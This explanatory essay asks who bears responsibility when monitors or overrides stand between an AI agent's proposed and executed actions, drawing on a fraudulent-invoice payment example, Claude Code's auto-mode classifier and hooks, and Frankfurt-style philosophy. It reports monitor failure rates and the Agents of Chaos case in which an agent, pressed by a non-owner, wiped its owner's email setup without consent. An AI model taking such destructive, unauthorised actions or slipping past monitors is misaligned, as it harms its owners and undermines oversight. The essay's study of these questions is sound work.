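# Who is responsible when a monitor or override decides what an AI agent does

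## How a monitor can come between an AI agent's choice and its action

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It may send emails, edit files or order goods. Some of those actions can do damage, so the people who run an agent often add a check, in which a person or a second program reviews an action before it takes effect and may stop or change it. What happens can then differ from what the agent chose. When something goes wrong, the fault might lie with the agent, with whoever had the power to intervene, or with whoever built the agent and its check.

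### A purchasing agent and its monitor

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The company owes $4,800 for an order of packaging and receives two invoices for it. The genuine invoice gives the bank account the company has always paid, while the forged one gives a new account that belongs to a fraudster. The agent reads both invoices and proposes a payment. Before any money moves, the payment is checked by a monitor, a person or program that watches the agent's proposals and can trigger an intervention.

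The agent here is the chooser, because its own decision process selects an action. Calling it the chooser doesn't settle whether anyone can properly blame a designed thing. The company's finance manager is the controller, who can block, replace or force the agent's actions, and does so mostly through the monitor. The designer is the software firm that built both the agent and the monitor.

Businesses already run systems much like this one. In *Issuing for agents*, the payments company Stripe explains how a business can give its purchasing agents their own cards. Each purchase attempt sends the business a request before the charge goes through, and the business's own program has two seconds to approve or decline it. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains that if the program doesn't answer in time, the payment goes through or fails automatically, according to settings fixed beforehand.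 A payment can therefore go through without an answer from the monitor, and the decision then belongs to whoever chose the settings, if it belongs to anyone.

### Proposed and executed actions

The action an agent selects, such as a payment, is its proposed action. The action that takes effect after any intervention is the executed action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added this distinction to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by rewarding it. An agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) that it picks action a in state s. Normally the agent performs the action it picks, so this probability is enough. To allow for intervention, the paper adds a second probability, P_A(a | π, s), that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. Without a monitor, this equals π(a | s).

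With a monitor, the probability that an agent proposes an action can differ greatly from the probability that the action is executed. Suppose the agent, faced with the two invoices, proposes paying the new account with probability 0.1, and the monitor stops every such payment. The probability of execution is then 0, and someone who saw only the bank statements would think the agent was perfectly careful.

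A controller can be related to the agent's payment in several ways, five of which matter here. In three of them (the idle override, replacement and forcing), the finance manager is dishonest and wants the money to reach the fraudster. In the other two, the manager is honest and wants the monitor to catch bad payments.

| Case | What the agent proposes | What the monitor or controller does | What the bank executes | Who selected the executed action |
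| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle override | Pay the new account | Nothing. Had the agent proposed anything else, the monitor would have sent the money to the new account anyway | $4,800 to the new account | The agent |
| Letting through | Pay the new account | The monitor could stop the payment, and approves it | $4,800 to the new account | The agent, with the monitor's approval |
| Blocking | Pay the new account | The monitor declines the payment | No payment | Nobody selected a payment; the controller, through the monitor, ensured that none went out |
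| Replacement | Pay the old account | The monitor swaps in the number of the new account | $4,800 to the new account | The controller, through the monitor |
| Forcing | Pay the new account | The controller has already altered the agent's decision process so that it proposes this | $4,800 to the new account | The controller, by way of the agent |

A monitor could also intervene when the agent isn't being dishonest, for example by replacing a payment meant for a fraudster with one to the real supplier.

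The idle override, letting through and forcing all leave the same record, in which the agent proposed the new account and the bank paid that account. Comparing the proposed action with the executed action therefore identifies only blocking and replacement. To tell the other three apart, an investigator has to find out what the monitor would have done in a situation that never arose, or what someone did to the agent's internals before the invoices arrived.

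Forcing is especially easy to miss. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong on interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed alternative. In that case the original policy still exists, so an investigator can compare it with what happened. If the manager retrains the agent instead, the agent has only the altered policy, and the actions it proposes match the ones it executes.

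### A monitor in daily use

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a programming agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its documentation describes an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in this mode unless someone has set another.

The classifier doesn't review every action. The user's rules for allowing or denying particular actions mostly apply first, and reading files or editing them inside the project folder usually goes ahead without review. The classifier either allows or blocks each action it reviews. By default it blocks, for example, mass deletion in cloud storage and merging code that no human has approved. Claude receives a reason for the block, in most sessions just the name of the rule, and may try another way. After three blocks in a row,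 or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who can approve the action on the screen. If the check runs on Anthropic's servers and no verdict comes back, Claude Code denies the action. Stripe customers, by contrast, can choose settings that approve payments on a timeout.

Existing tools also let a monitor replace an agent's action with a different one. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains how to write a hook, a small function that runs at a set moment, such as when the agent is about to use a tool. A hook can allow the action, block it, refer it to a person or change its contents. In one example, the agent asks to write a file and the hook changes the path so that the file goes to a walled-off folder instead. A hook that changed a bank account number in the same way would be the replacement case from the table.

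Human and automated monitors both commonly let dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts in a coding session. Only 143 of them refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands but let through 116 that it could have stopped. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they probably had less reason to read carefully than real owners would. But real users don't seem very watchful either, since they approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are presumably harmless.

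The roles of chooser, controller and designer are hard to separate here, and Anthropic, the user and the administrator share the controller's power. Anthropic designed both the agent and the classifier, and in many sessions it also runs the check. The user writes rules and can clear some blocks. An administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

### Five suspects and no verdict

Even without a monitor, people who watch an agent closely may be unable to say who is responsible for what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them.

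A researcher who did not own an agent named Ash trusted it with a made-up password, then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some back and forth, it offered to reset the whole email account, asked for and received confirmation, and wiped its own mail set-up. Ash's owner had not agreed to any of this and had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The email was still on the mail provider's website.

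Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault and name five candidates: the researcher who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted command access, and the company whose training produced a model that gives way under this kind of pressure. They don't pick one, concluding that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". They were looking for failures that can happen and did not estimate how often they do, so the episode is a single example. It is still informative, because they had the full logs and did not settle on one responsible party. A monitor might have prevented the reset, but if it had approved the reset, there would have been a sixth candidate for blame.

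The proposal for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, raises the question of who is accountable for a mistaken transaction: the user, the developer of the shopping agent, the merchant, the payment network or the payment processor. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from a workshop of thirty specialists. One agent may combine a model, tools, data and services that different parties maintain, and the more steps the agent takes, the harder it becomes to identify who controlled the decision that mattered.

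Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, though perhaps none of them would have killed anyone alone.

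### Four things "responsible" can mean

The question is difficult partly because "Who is responsible?" can mean who or what caused the outcome, who owes an explanation, who is to blame or who can be sued, and these need not be the same party. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these senses in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, building on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

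An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes. The forger who sent the invoice, the agent that proposed paying it and the monitor that approved the payment all helped cause the $4,800 loss.

An actor is morally responsible for an outcome if it came from the actor's own voluntary action, so that others can fairly ask the actor for its reasons. For example, if a finance manager personally approves a payment to a new account, the company's directors can ask why.

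An actor is culpable if it is morally responsible and fell short of a duty or standard of care. Company rules require phoning the supplier before anyone pays a changed account, and the manager didn't.

An actor is legally liable if the law can punish it or make it pay compensation. If the manager's carelessness on the job wrongfully harms an outsider, the company may have to pay, even though the directors did nothing wrong.

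(Porter and colleagues don't use the word "culpable" for the third of these. They speak of moral accountability, and they treat it as something that moral responsibility makes possible and doesn't guarantee.)

If the manager had made the phone call and a skilled impostor had answered, the manager would still have approved the payment and would still owe the directors an explanation, but the explanation would be a good one and blame would be out of place. Porter and colleagues make the general point that causing an outcome is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either. Proof that the monitor's approval helped cause the loss therefore does not settle the question of fault.

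### The conditions for moral responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions for human moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome. They must know about the possible consequences and be able to weigh them. They must also choose freely, which rules out an act that outside forces completely determined.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, turns these into a schema that could apply to a machine. An agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if three things hold:

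- Control: the agent had control over the action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else.

The knowledge condition is part of the definition of responsibility but itself refers to responsibility, so the definition is circular. Beckers acknowledges this and removes the circularity by stating the condition in terms of the probabilities the agent assigned before acting. Like Porter and colleagues, Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and as coming before it.

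When the schema is applied to the purchasing agent, different cases fail at different points. In the replacement case, the agent proposed paying the old account, so it is hard to see how its choice caused the fraudster to get the money. When the monitor lets the payment through, causation is easy to establish, but it is doubtful that the agent had the required knowledge. If the forgery was good enough, the agent had no reason to think that paying the other account would turn out any better.

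Control is harder to assess. To avoid the debate over free will, Beckers adopts a modest reading on which an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. That works well enough for an agent that nobody has tampered with. But if the manager rewrites the agent's decision process and the new program runs correctly, the agent still seems, on this reading, to have been in control when it proposed the new account. On the encyclopedia's reading, it looks more like someone forced to act, which is a standard excuse. Somebody has to decide which program counts as the agent's own, because the schema doesn't settle that.

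The idle override raises a different problem. The encyclopedia's entry ties the causal condition to avoidability. It makes no sense to blame a person for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. The purchasing agent could not have kept the money from the fraudster, because the monitor would have sent it there if the agent had proposed anything else. Yet nothing interfered with the agent's decision, and the monitor did nothing, a combination philosophers study as Frankfurt cases.

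## When the override was ready but never used

Under the Principle of Alternative Possibilities (PAP), which is old and widely accepted, a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The principle seems to excuse the purchasing agent, because with the idle override in place, the agent could not have kept the money from the fraudster. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the principle is false, using a story with much the same structure. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right, but most objections to his argument don't excuse the agent.

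### Why PAP looks true

People often excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it", and others often accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. Kurt seems blameworthy until we learn that a bully forced him to do it, or that someone had brainwashed him. In either case he could not have done otherwise, and it is natural to think that this is why he is excused.

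Philosophers also argue for PAP from the premise that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If Kristin deserves blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, so she must have been able to refrain. David Widerker challenges anyone who blames a person to say what that person should have done instead. Someone who coughs loudly in a lecture because a bug flew into his mouth can fairly ask the lecturer this, and the lecturer has no good answer. Both arguments apply only to blame, not praise, because a person who acts well has already done what she ought to do.

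The brainwashed Kurt had no alternative, but he had also lost the ability to think the matter over properly, and that loss may be what excuses him. Storrs-Fox (2025) argues that cases of inability give PAP only weak support, even if arguments like Frankfurt's fail to defeat it. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which a person has no alternative but nobody has interfered with their thinking.

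### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, worked towards such a person by considering threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. If the threat frightened Jones so badly that he forgot his earlier decision and acted from fear alone, he has an excuse. But if he acted only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks the threat does not affect his responsibility, even though he would have given in to it.

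A defender of PAP can answer that Jones was able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so he had an alternative after all. Frankfurt changed the example to rule this out:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not show his hand. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and he is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide.
2. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will make him decide on it and perform it. He may use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain, whatever it takes to leave Jones no alternative.
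3. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing.
4. Because of Black, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had never taken an interest in him.

If steps 4 and 5 are both true, PAP is false. Frankfurt defends step 5 by imagining the case without Black. Jones would still have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's readiness doesn't help explain the act and should carry no weight in judging Jones. Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not morally responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This principle still excuses Kurt if he acted only because of the brainwashing, but it doesn't excuse Jones.

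Frankfurt notes that a machine programmed to do Black's job would serve equally well, and Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, uses a computer. In that version, Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. The computer monitors Jones through the device and, if he shows an inclination to vote for Carter, makes him choose Reagan. Jones votes for Reagan unprompted, so the computer doesn't intervene.

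### The same story with invoices

Suppose the purchasing agent has been told to check any changed bank account with the supplier, but skips the check to finish sooner. It proposes paying the new account. The dishonest manager's monitor does nothing, though it would have sent the money there if the agent had not.

Without the monitor, the agent would have read the same invoices, skipped the same check and proposed the same payment. So if Frankfurt is right, the idle monitor doesn't excuse the agent, which deserves whatever blame it would have deserved without the monitor. This doesn't show that anyone can properly blame a piece of software.

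Black would have changed what Jones decided, while the manager's monitor would have changed only what happened after the agent decided. So the agent could have proposed paying the old account, even though the fraudster would still have got the money. John Locke described a similar situation in 1689. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He could not have left, but he could have tried the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates his staying, which he could not avoid, from his decision to stay, which he could. Someone who believes in PAP can blame him for the decision and, in the same way, blame the agent for its proposal.

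A true Frankfurt case needs an override on the decision itself. The manager could install a program that monitors the agent's internal states. If the agent starts to lean towards the old account, the program alters its decision process so that the agent proposes the new one. In this case, the agent leans towards the new account on its own, so the program never intervenes.

Some critics find Frankfurt cases too bizarre to teach anything about ordinary responsibility, and would keep the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP) as a rule for ordinary circumstances. That position is harder to defend when the chooser is an AI agent, because monitors are meant to stand ready to intervene.

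### Control without alternatives

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from cases like these that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the act. In their most ordinary example, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and steered the car right. Sally steers the car, although she could not have made it go anywhere else.

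In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) says that Sally has guidance control because she actually guides the car in a certain way. She lacks regulative control, the power to guide it in a different way. Drivers normally have both, so it is easy to assume that they always go together. A driver who jerks the wheel while sneezing has neither at that moment, because he causes the car to turn without guiding it. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

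In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza give a first approximation of guidance control. The act must come from the agent's own mechanism, and that mechanism must be responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" here means only the way the choice came about, such as ordinary deliberation. To test for responsiveness, one keeps the mechanism fixed, imagines different reasons and asks whether the agent would choose differently. Black's standby device doesn't affect this test, because if the device took over, the choice would come about through a different mechanism.

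Being responsive to reasons involves recognising them and acting on them, and Fischer and Ravizza set a much stricter standard for recognising. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises their view as requiring an agent to be regularly receptive to reasons but only weakly reactive to them. Roughly, the agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but it need only act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. Alfred Mele has objected that the requirement for acting is too weak.

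Suppose an investigator reruns the purchasing agent with the same model and instructions but adds an email from the supplier confirming that its account hasn't changed. If the agent now proposes the old account, it has recognised a reason and acted on it. If it proposes the new account whatever anyone tells it, it probably lacks guidance control, and the investigator has to look elsewhere for someone to blame.

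It is less clear what would make the mechanism the agent's own. Fischer includes this condition because hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could produce a process that responds well to reasons but isn't the person's own. On his account, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves in a certain way and taking responsibility for acting from it. A purchasing agent probably has no such beliefs about itself. Fischer knows that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory and says he could drop it if necessary. The theory would then need another account of ownership to distinguish the untouched agent from one whose decision process the manager had rewritten.

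### The payment and the loss

Even if the unused override doesn't excuse the agent, it may leave the agent responsible for fewer things. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, discusses a principle that captures Frankfurt's reasoning: if a fact is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an act, it is irrelevant to the person's moral responsibility. Stated so broadly, the principle faces counterexamples. Suppose John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save her and walks on. He seems responsible for failing to save her if he is right, but not if sharks he didn't know about would have eaten him before he reached her, even though the sharks don't explain why he walked on.

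Fischer replies by narrowing the principle. In his version, a fact that doesn't explain the act can't determine whether a person is responsible for anything, but it can affect what the person is responsible for and how much. John is responsible for not trying, whether or not there were sharks.

Under the narrower principle, the agent in the invoice case can be responsible for making the payment but not for the fraudster having the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction in the voting case. Jones may be responsible for voting Republican without being responsible for the Republican having one more vote, which would have happened whatever he decided.

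William Rowe's example supports the opposite conclusion. You throw a switch that sends a train down a track where someone has tied up a dog, and the train kills it. Unknown to you, Peter would have thrown the switch if you hadn't. Rowe holds you responsible for the dog's death because you caused it, even though you could not have prevented it. If Rowe is right, the agent is responsible for the loss as well as the payment, provided that it caused the loss. Causal equations can make that condition precise. Rowe's verdict is plausible, and it would be strange if Peter's presence meant that nobody was responsible for the dog's death. But the example relies on a further intuition against PAP's counterpart for consequences, which a defender of that principle may not share.

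### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

Jones could still have avoided voting for Reagan *on his own*, though the computer would then have made him vote for Reagan anyway. Several defenders of PAP have tried to base his responsibility on alternatives like this, which Fischer calls flickers of freedom. Peter van Inwagen's version relies on the theory that an event with different causes would have been a different event. A vote produced by the computer would then have been a different vote, so Jones could have prevented the one he actually cast.

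Fischer doubts the theory. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it is hard to believe that it would have been a different attack. Fischer also argues that, even if van Inwagen is right about events, he has confused the possibility of something different happening with the ability to do something different. In the alternative story, the computer cuts off Jones's reasoning and produces a choice unrelated to it. Jones would have been a puppet, and the fact that someone could have made him one seems a poor basis for blaming him.

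Defenders of flickers have two answers. The alternative may matter only as a sign that nothing had already determined Jones's choice, in which case it doesn't have to be something Jones does. Or perhaps Jones does something in the alternative story by refraining from the choice he makes in the actual one. The second answer uses "doing" in a very loose sense. Flickers are more convincing when the override acts only on the payment, because the agent's alternative is then a complete proposal that comes from its own reasoning. But that alternative makes the agent easier to blame, so it doesn't excuse the agent.

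Another defense of PAP distinguishes two senses of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he has the skill, but not in the sense that he has the opportunity. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to vote for Carter, because an idle device doesn't affect his ability to deliberate. Some philosophers, including Kadri Vihvelin, hold that PAP requires only this general ability. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, she agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but thinks his stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes PAP.

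The purchasing agent also keeps its general ability to pick the right account, so on this reading PAP gives it no excuse. But the reading gives up much of what made PAP attractive. Tim has the general ability to drive, yet it would be absurd to blame him for not driving an injured hiker to hospital if he could not use that ability there and then. Black creates the same sort of inability for Jones. *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* raises a different objection, arguing that Vihvelin's position is incompatible with the existence of similar cases in which a standby intervener *gives* someone an ability.

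### Levy's drowning child

Neil Levy used cases of that kind against Frankfurt. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova 2014) retells one of them. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well and thinks she could manage a rescue, but she has a phobia of deep water, and panic would stop her. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip and will dampen her fear if she decides to try. She doesn't try, and the child drowns. Jillian seems responsible for the death, because with the neurosurgeon standing by she would have succeeded if she had tried. Without him, she could be blamed for not trying, but not for the death.

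The neurosurgeon never does anything, yet his presence seems to change what Jillian is able to do. If an idle intervener can add a capacity, perhaps he can also take one away. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy concludes that it isn't safe to assume that Jones keeps the capacities that responsibility requires when Black is standing by. This is an attack on step 5 of Frankfurt's argument, which relies on Black's making no difference.

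Cova points out that Jillian's case is about an omission. What people omit to do depends on what they could have done, so the neurosurgeon's presence turns her failure to try into a failure to rescue. Jones's vote is an action, which depends on what actually happened. Cova adds that gaining or losing a capacity of this kind matters only when it changes what is possible for the agent. The neurosurgeon makes a rescue possible for Jillian, whereas Jones has only one course open to him in any case, so he has no further possibility to lose. Levy would have a stronger case if Black's presence could remove a capacity that every responsible act requires, such as the ability to respond to reasons. But Jillian's story doesn't show an intervener who never acts adding such a capacity because, as Cova argues, she had it all along and her phobia only masked it.

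Cova also shows that Frankfurt's conclusion needn't depend on comparing Jones with an ordinary voter, because one can look at Jones directly and judge that he is responsible. To see whether people do this, Cova gave 200 people a story in which Mr. Green has a device put in Mr. Jones's brain to make him decide to steal a car at midnight. At midnight, Jones decides on his own to steal it. Of the 179 people who agreed that Jones could not have avoided the theft, 163 held him morally responsible. Only 82 of the 179 said they had compared the story with one in which Green was absent, and those who hadn't were not significantly less likely to hold Jones responsible.

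A survey can't show that the common judgement is correct. Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* examines Levy's suspicion that the judgement comes from a prejudice in favour of what is inside a person's head. Still, much of PAP's appeal comes from ordinary judgements about people like Kurt, so its defenders can't easily dismiss ordinary judgements about Jones.

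Even if Levy's objection fails, his example helps show that a monitor that never intervenes can add to what an agent is responsible for. Suppose the purchasing agent can't phone suppliers, but the monitor would place the call if the agent asked. If the agent doesn't ask, it has failed to verify the account, whereas without the monitor it could only have failed to try.

### The problem of the prior sign

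Black has to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it, so he needs a sign. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet used this detail to argue that no such story can refute PAP, whether or not the sign guarantees the decision.

If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, something settled that decision before he made it. Many defenders of PAP think that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determined, so they will deny that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt can't just assume that he is. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can show the sign, which leads Black not to intervene, and then decide the other way, so he has a real alternative.

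Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, accepts the first possibility. Suppose that determinism is true and that Jones raises his left eyebrow when he is going to vote for Obama and his right when he is going to vote for Romney. Black sees the left eyebrow go up and doesn't intervene. At this point, Fischer claims only that *if* Jones isn't responsible, the reason isn't that he lacked an alternative. Whether determinism removes responsibility in some other way is a separate question, and Fischer argues that it doesn't.

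Derk Pereboom tries to build a case in which nothing determines the decision. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He is inclined to claim it, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Such a reason might occur to him at any moment, though he might cheat even then. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe choose to cheat if it detects such a reason. None occurs to him, he chooses to cheat, and the device stays idle. Joe can't choose honesty unless a strong moral reason occurs to him first, so the device only has to detect that reason and doesn't require any sign that he is going to cheat.

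Alfred Mele and David Robb remove the sign. In their case, Black sets up a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment. The process runs alongside Jones's deliberation without affecting it. Jones makes the decision on his own at that moment, and the process has no effect. But to guarantee the result, Black must also have neutralised whatever in Jones's brain would have produced a different decision. Critics reply that a brain in which every other decision is blocked looks very much like one that determines its owner's choice.

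Pereboom's case seems the better of the two because it leaves Joe's actual deliberation open until he chooses. He still has an alternative, since a moral reason might have occurred to him. Fischer regards such alternatives as mere flickers, but concedes that nobody has produced a convincing case without any. That makes it hard to call PAP refuted. The unused override is still not an excuse, because PAP's defenders use these remaining alternatives to hold Jones responsible.

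### An agent that can be copied

These philosophers were writing about human choosers, so what follows for software is an inference from their arguments. Black had to read Jones's face, but the controller of a software agent can copy the agent, show the copy the two invoices and see what it proposes before the original starts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the controller reproduces the same random numbers and every other detail of the run, though, the copy will propose what the original is going to propose, so its proposal is close to a perfect prior sign.

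It also puts the agent on the deterministic side of the dilemma. The copy is a reliable guide because the program, the invoices and the random numbers fix the proposal. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will say that the agent was never responsible, but they would have to say the same about an unmonitored agent, so the monitor isn't what excuses it. Fischer's conditional conclusion therefore fits this agent well. The controller can also run the agent again without the monitor to see whether it takes the same steps, which Frankfurt could only stipulate about Jones.

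Fischer notes that anyone who knew about Black's computer could predict that Jones would vote for Reagan, even if nothing determined Jones's own decision, because the computer would produce that vote if Jones didn't. This prediction doesn't cover how the vote will come about. A matching copy of the purchasing agent predicts both what the agent will do and how it will come to do it, so Fischer's example doesn't show that the agent's decision could be predicted this way without being determined.

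Suppose instead that the controller can't reproduce the random numbers. If the agent has a 0.1 probability of proposing the new account, about ten of a hundred copies will propose it, and the controller still won't know what the original will do. The original now has an alternative in the sense that a different number would have led to a different proposal, but it is hard to see that alternative as something the agent was able to *do*. Fischer makes the same objection to any alternative that is arbitrary or accidental from the agent's point of view, because adding one to a story can't give someone control that was missing before.

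Chance need not destroy control either. In a variation from Fischer, Black flips a coin just before Jones votes. On heads he lets Jones vote for Obama, as Jones is about to do, and on tails he makes him vote for Romney. The coin lands heads. If the scene could be replayed many times, Jones's vote would vary, yet his actual deliberation is the same as it would have been without the coin. A software agent can be replayed, but the comparison is imperfect because Black's coin is outside Jones's deliberation, while the agent's random numbers are part of how it selects an action. One has to test a process of that kind to find out whether it responds to reasons.

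### Credit for good conduct under a monitor

Now suppose the finance manager is honest. The agent checks the new account, discovers the forgery and proposes paying the old account. The monitor approves this payment unchanged, but would have stopped any payment to the new account. It may seem odd to give the agent credit for avoiding a payment it could not have made.

Frankfurt thought it just as unreasonable to withhold praise from Jones because of Black as to excuse him. Praise may even be easier to justify than blame when someone could not have done otherwise. Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when ordered to recant, that he could do no other, and people tend to admire him more for it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued instead that if Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, the praise belongs to Cato's constitution, which was not Cato's own work. Many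 defenders of PAP explain Luther's credit by the earlier choices that formed his character. Reid's argument also counts against praising an AI agent, whose constitution is largely its designer's work, but it applies equally whether or not anyone is monitoring the agent.

Susan Wolf in 1980 and Dana Nelkin in 2011 argued that praise and blame have different requirements. They held that a responsible agent needs the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has that ability and can deserve praise even if they couldn't have done wrong, but blame requires that the person could have done right instead. On this view, the careful purchasing agent earns full credit despite the honest monitor, if software can earn credit at all.

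On the same view, the careless agent deserves blame only if it could have done right, so the dishonest manager's override is more of a problem. The agent could at least have proposed the old account if the override acts on the payment, but not if it acts on the decision, unless a general ability to propose it is enough. An unused override is therefore more promising as an excuse for bad conduct than as a reason to withhold credit for good conduct.

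Credit also depends on why the agent behaved well. If it made the check because the invoice looked suspicious, the monitor didn't affect its choice. If it proposed the old account only because it expected the monitor to catch anything else, it deserves little credit for honesty. In that case it resembles the Jones who acted from fear of the threat. A record that the agent proposed the right payment and the monitor approved it fits either explanation.

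The agent may also deserve credit for only some of what it didn't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version of PAP for omissions, on which Emily gets credit for not cheating in a test only if she could have cheated. By that standard, the agent gets no credit for not sending the money to the fraudster, since the monitor would have stopped it, but it can get credit for not proposing the transfer. The standard is open to dispute, since Fischer and Ravizza once held that omissions require alternatives even though actions don't, but later withdrew the claim.

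However, the honest monitor guaranteed less than Black did. If the agent had proposed paying the new account, the monitor would have declined the payment, keeping the $4,800 from the fraudster but leaving the real supplier unpaid. The supplier got the money because of the agent's choice. Since the agent could have failed to pay the supplier, even a strict believer in PAP has no reason to deny it credit for doing so.

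## When the action is blocked, replaced or forced

When a monitor intervenes, an agent may be responsible for its decision but not for what followed, or for neither. Much depends on whether the intervention changes only the action or also the decision behind it.

### A bad payment that never went out

Suppose two companies use copies of the same purchasing agent and receive the same two invoices. Both copies propose paying the new account without checking with the supplier. At one company, an honest monitor declines the payment. At the other, the monitor doesn't answer in time, the settings approve the payment by default, and the fraudster gets $4,800. Most people would probably be angrier with the copy whose payment went through, even though it seems unfair to blame it more when both copies made the same choice.

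Philosophers call this problem moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) starts from the Control Principle, the principle that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It seems to follow that two people shouldn't be judged differently if they differ only in factors beyond their control. Ordinary judgements often conflict with this plausible conclusion.

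Thomas Nagel's essay on moral luck, which McCracken and Stanley reprint in *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will regret only slight carelessness, though he was just as careless. A would-be murderer's guilt can likewise seem to depend on whether a bird flew into the path of the bullet. The monitor that declined the payment blocked the agent's action as the bird blocks the bullet.

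Nagel suggests that a person's overall culpability in such cases corresponds to their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be exact arithmetic. A blocked payment does no harm, so the product would be zero, but a failed attempt can still be blameworthy, as a failed murder plainly is. Nagel doesn't think the conflict between the Control Principle and judging people by outcomes has a solution. Luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, so applying the principle strictly would leave almost nothing to judge.

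Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and may want to make amends. Some opponents of moral luck use this regret to explain why people react differently to a driver who hit a child and one who didn't. They think it reasonable to expect more remorse from the first, even if neither deserves more blame. A purchasing agent may feel no remorse, but its owner can still compensate whoever lost money.

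### Whether a failed attempt deserves equal blame

One argument for equal blame is that outcomes affect people's judgements mainly as evidence. Observers seldom know how firmly a person intended harm, and success suggests that he meant it. Kneer and Machery's experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly support this. When people compared two stories that differed only in outcome, they tended to blame both characters equally. When each person read only one story, those who read the one with the worse outcome blamed the character more, but almost entirely because they thought that character had been more negligent.

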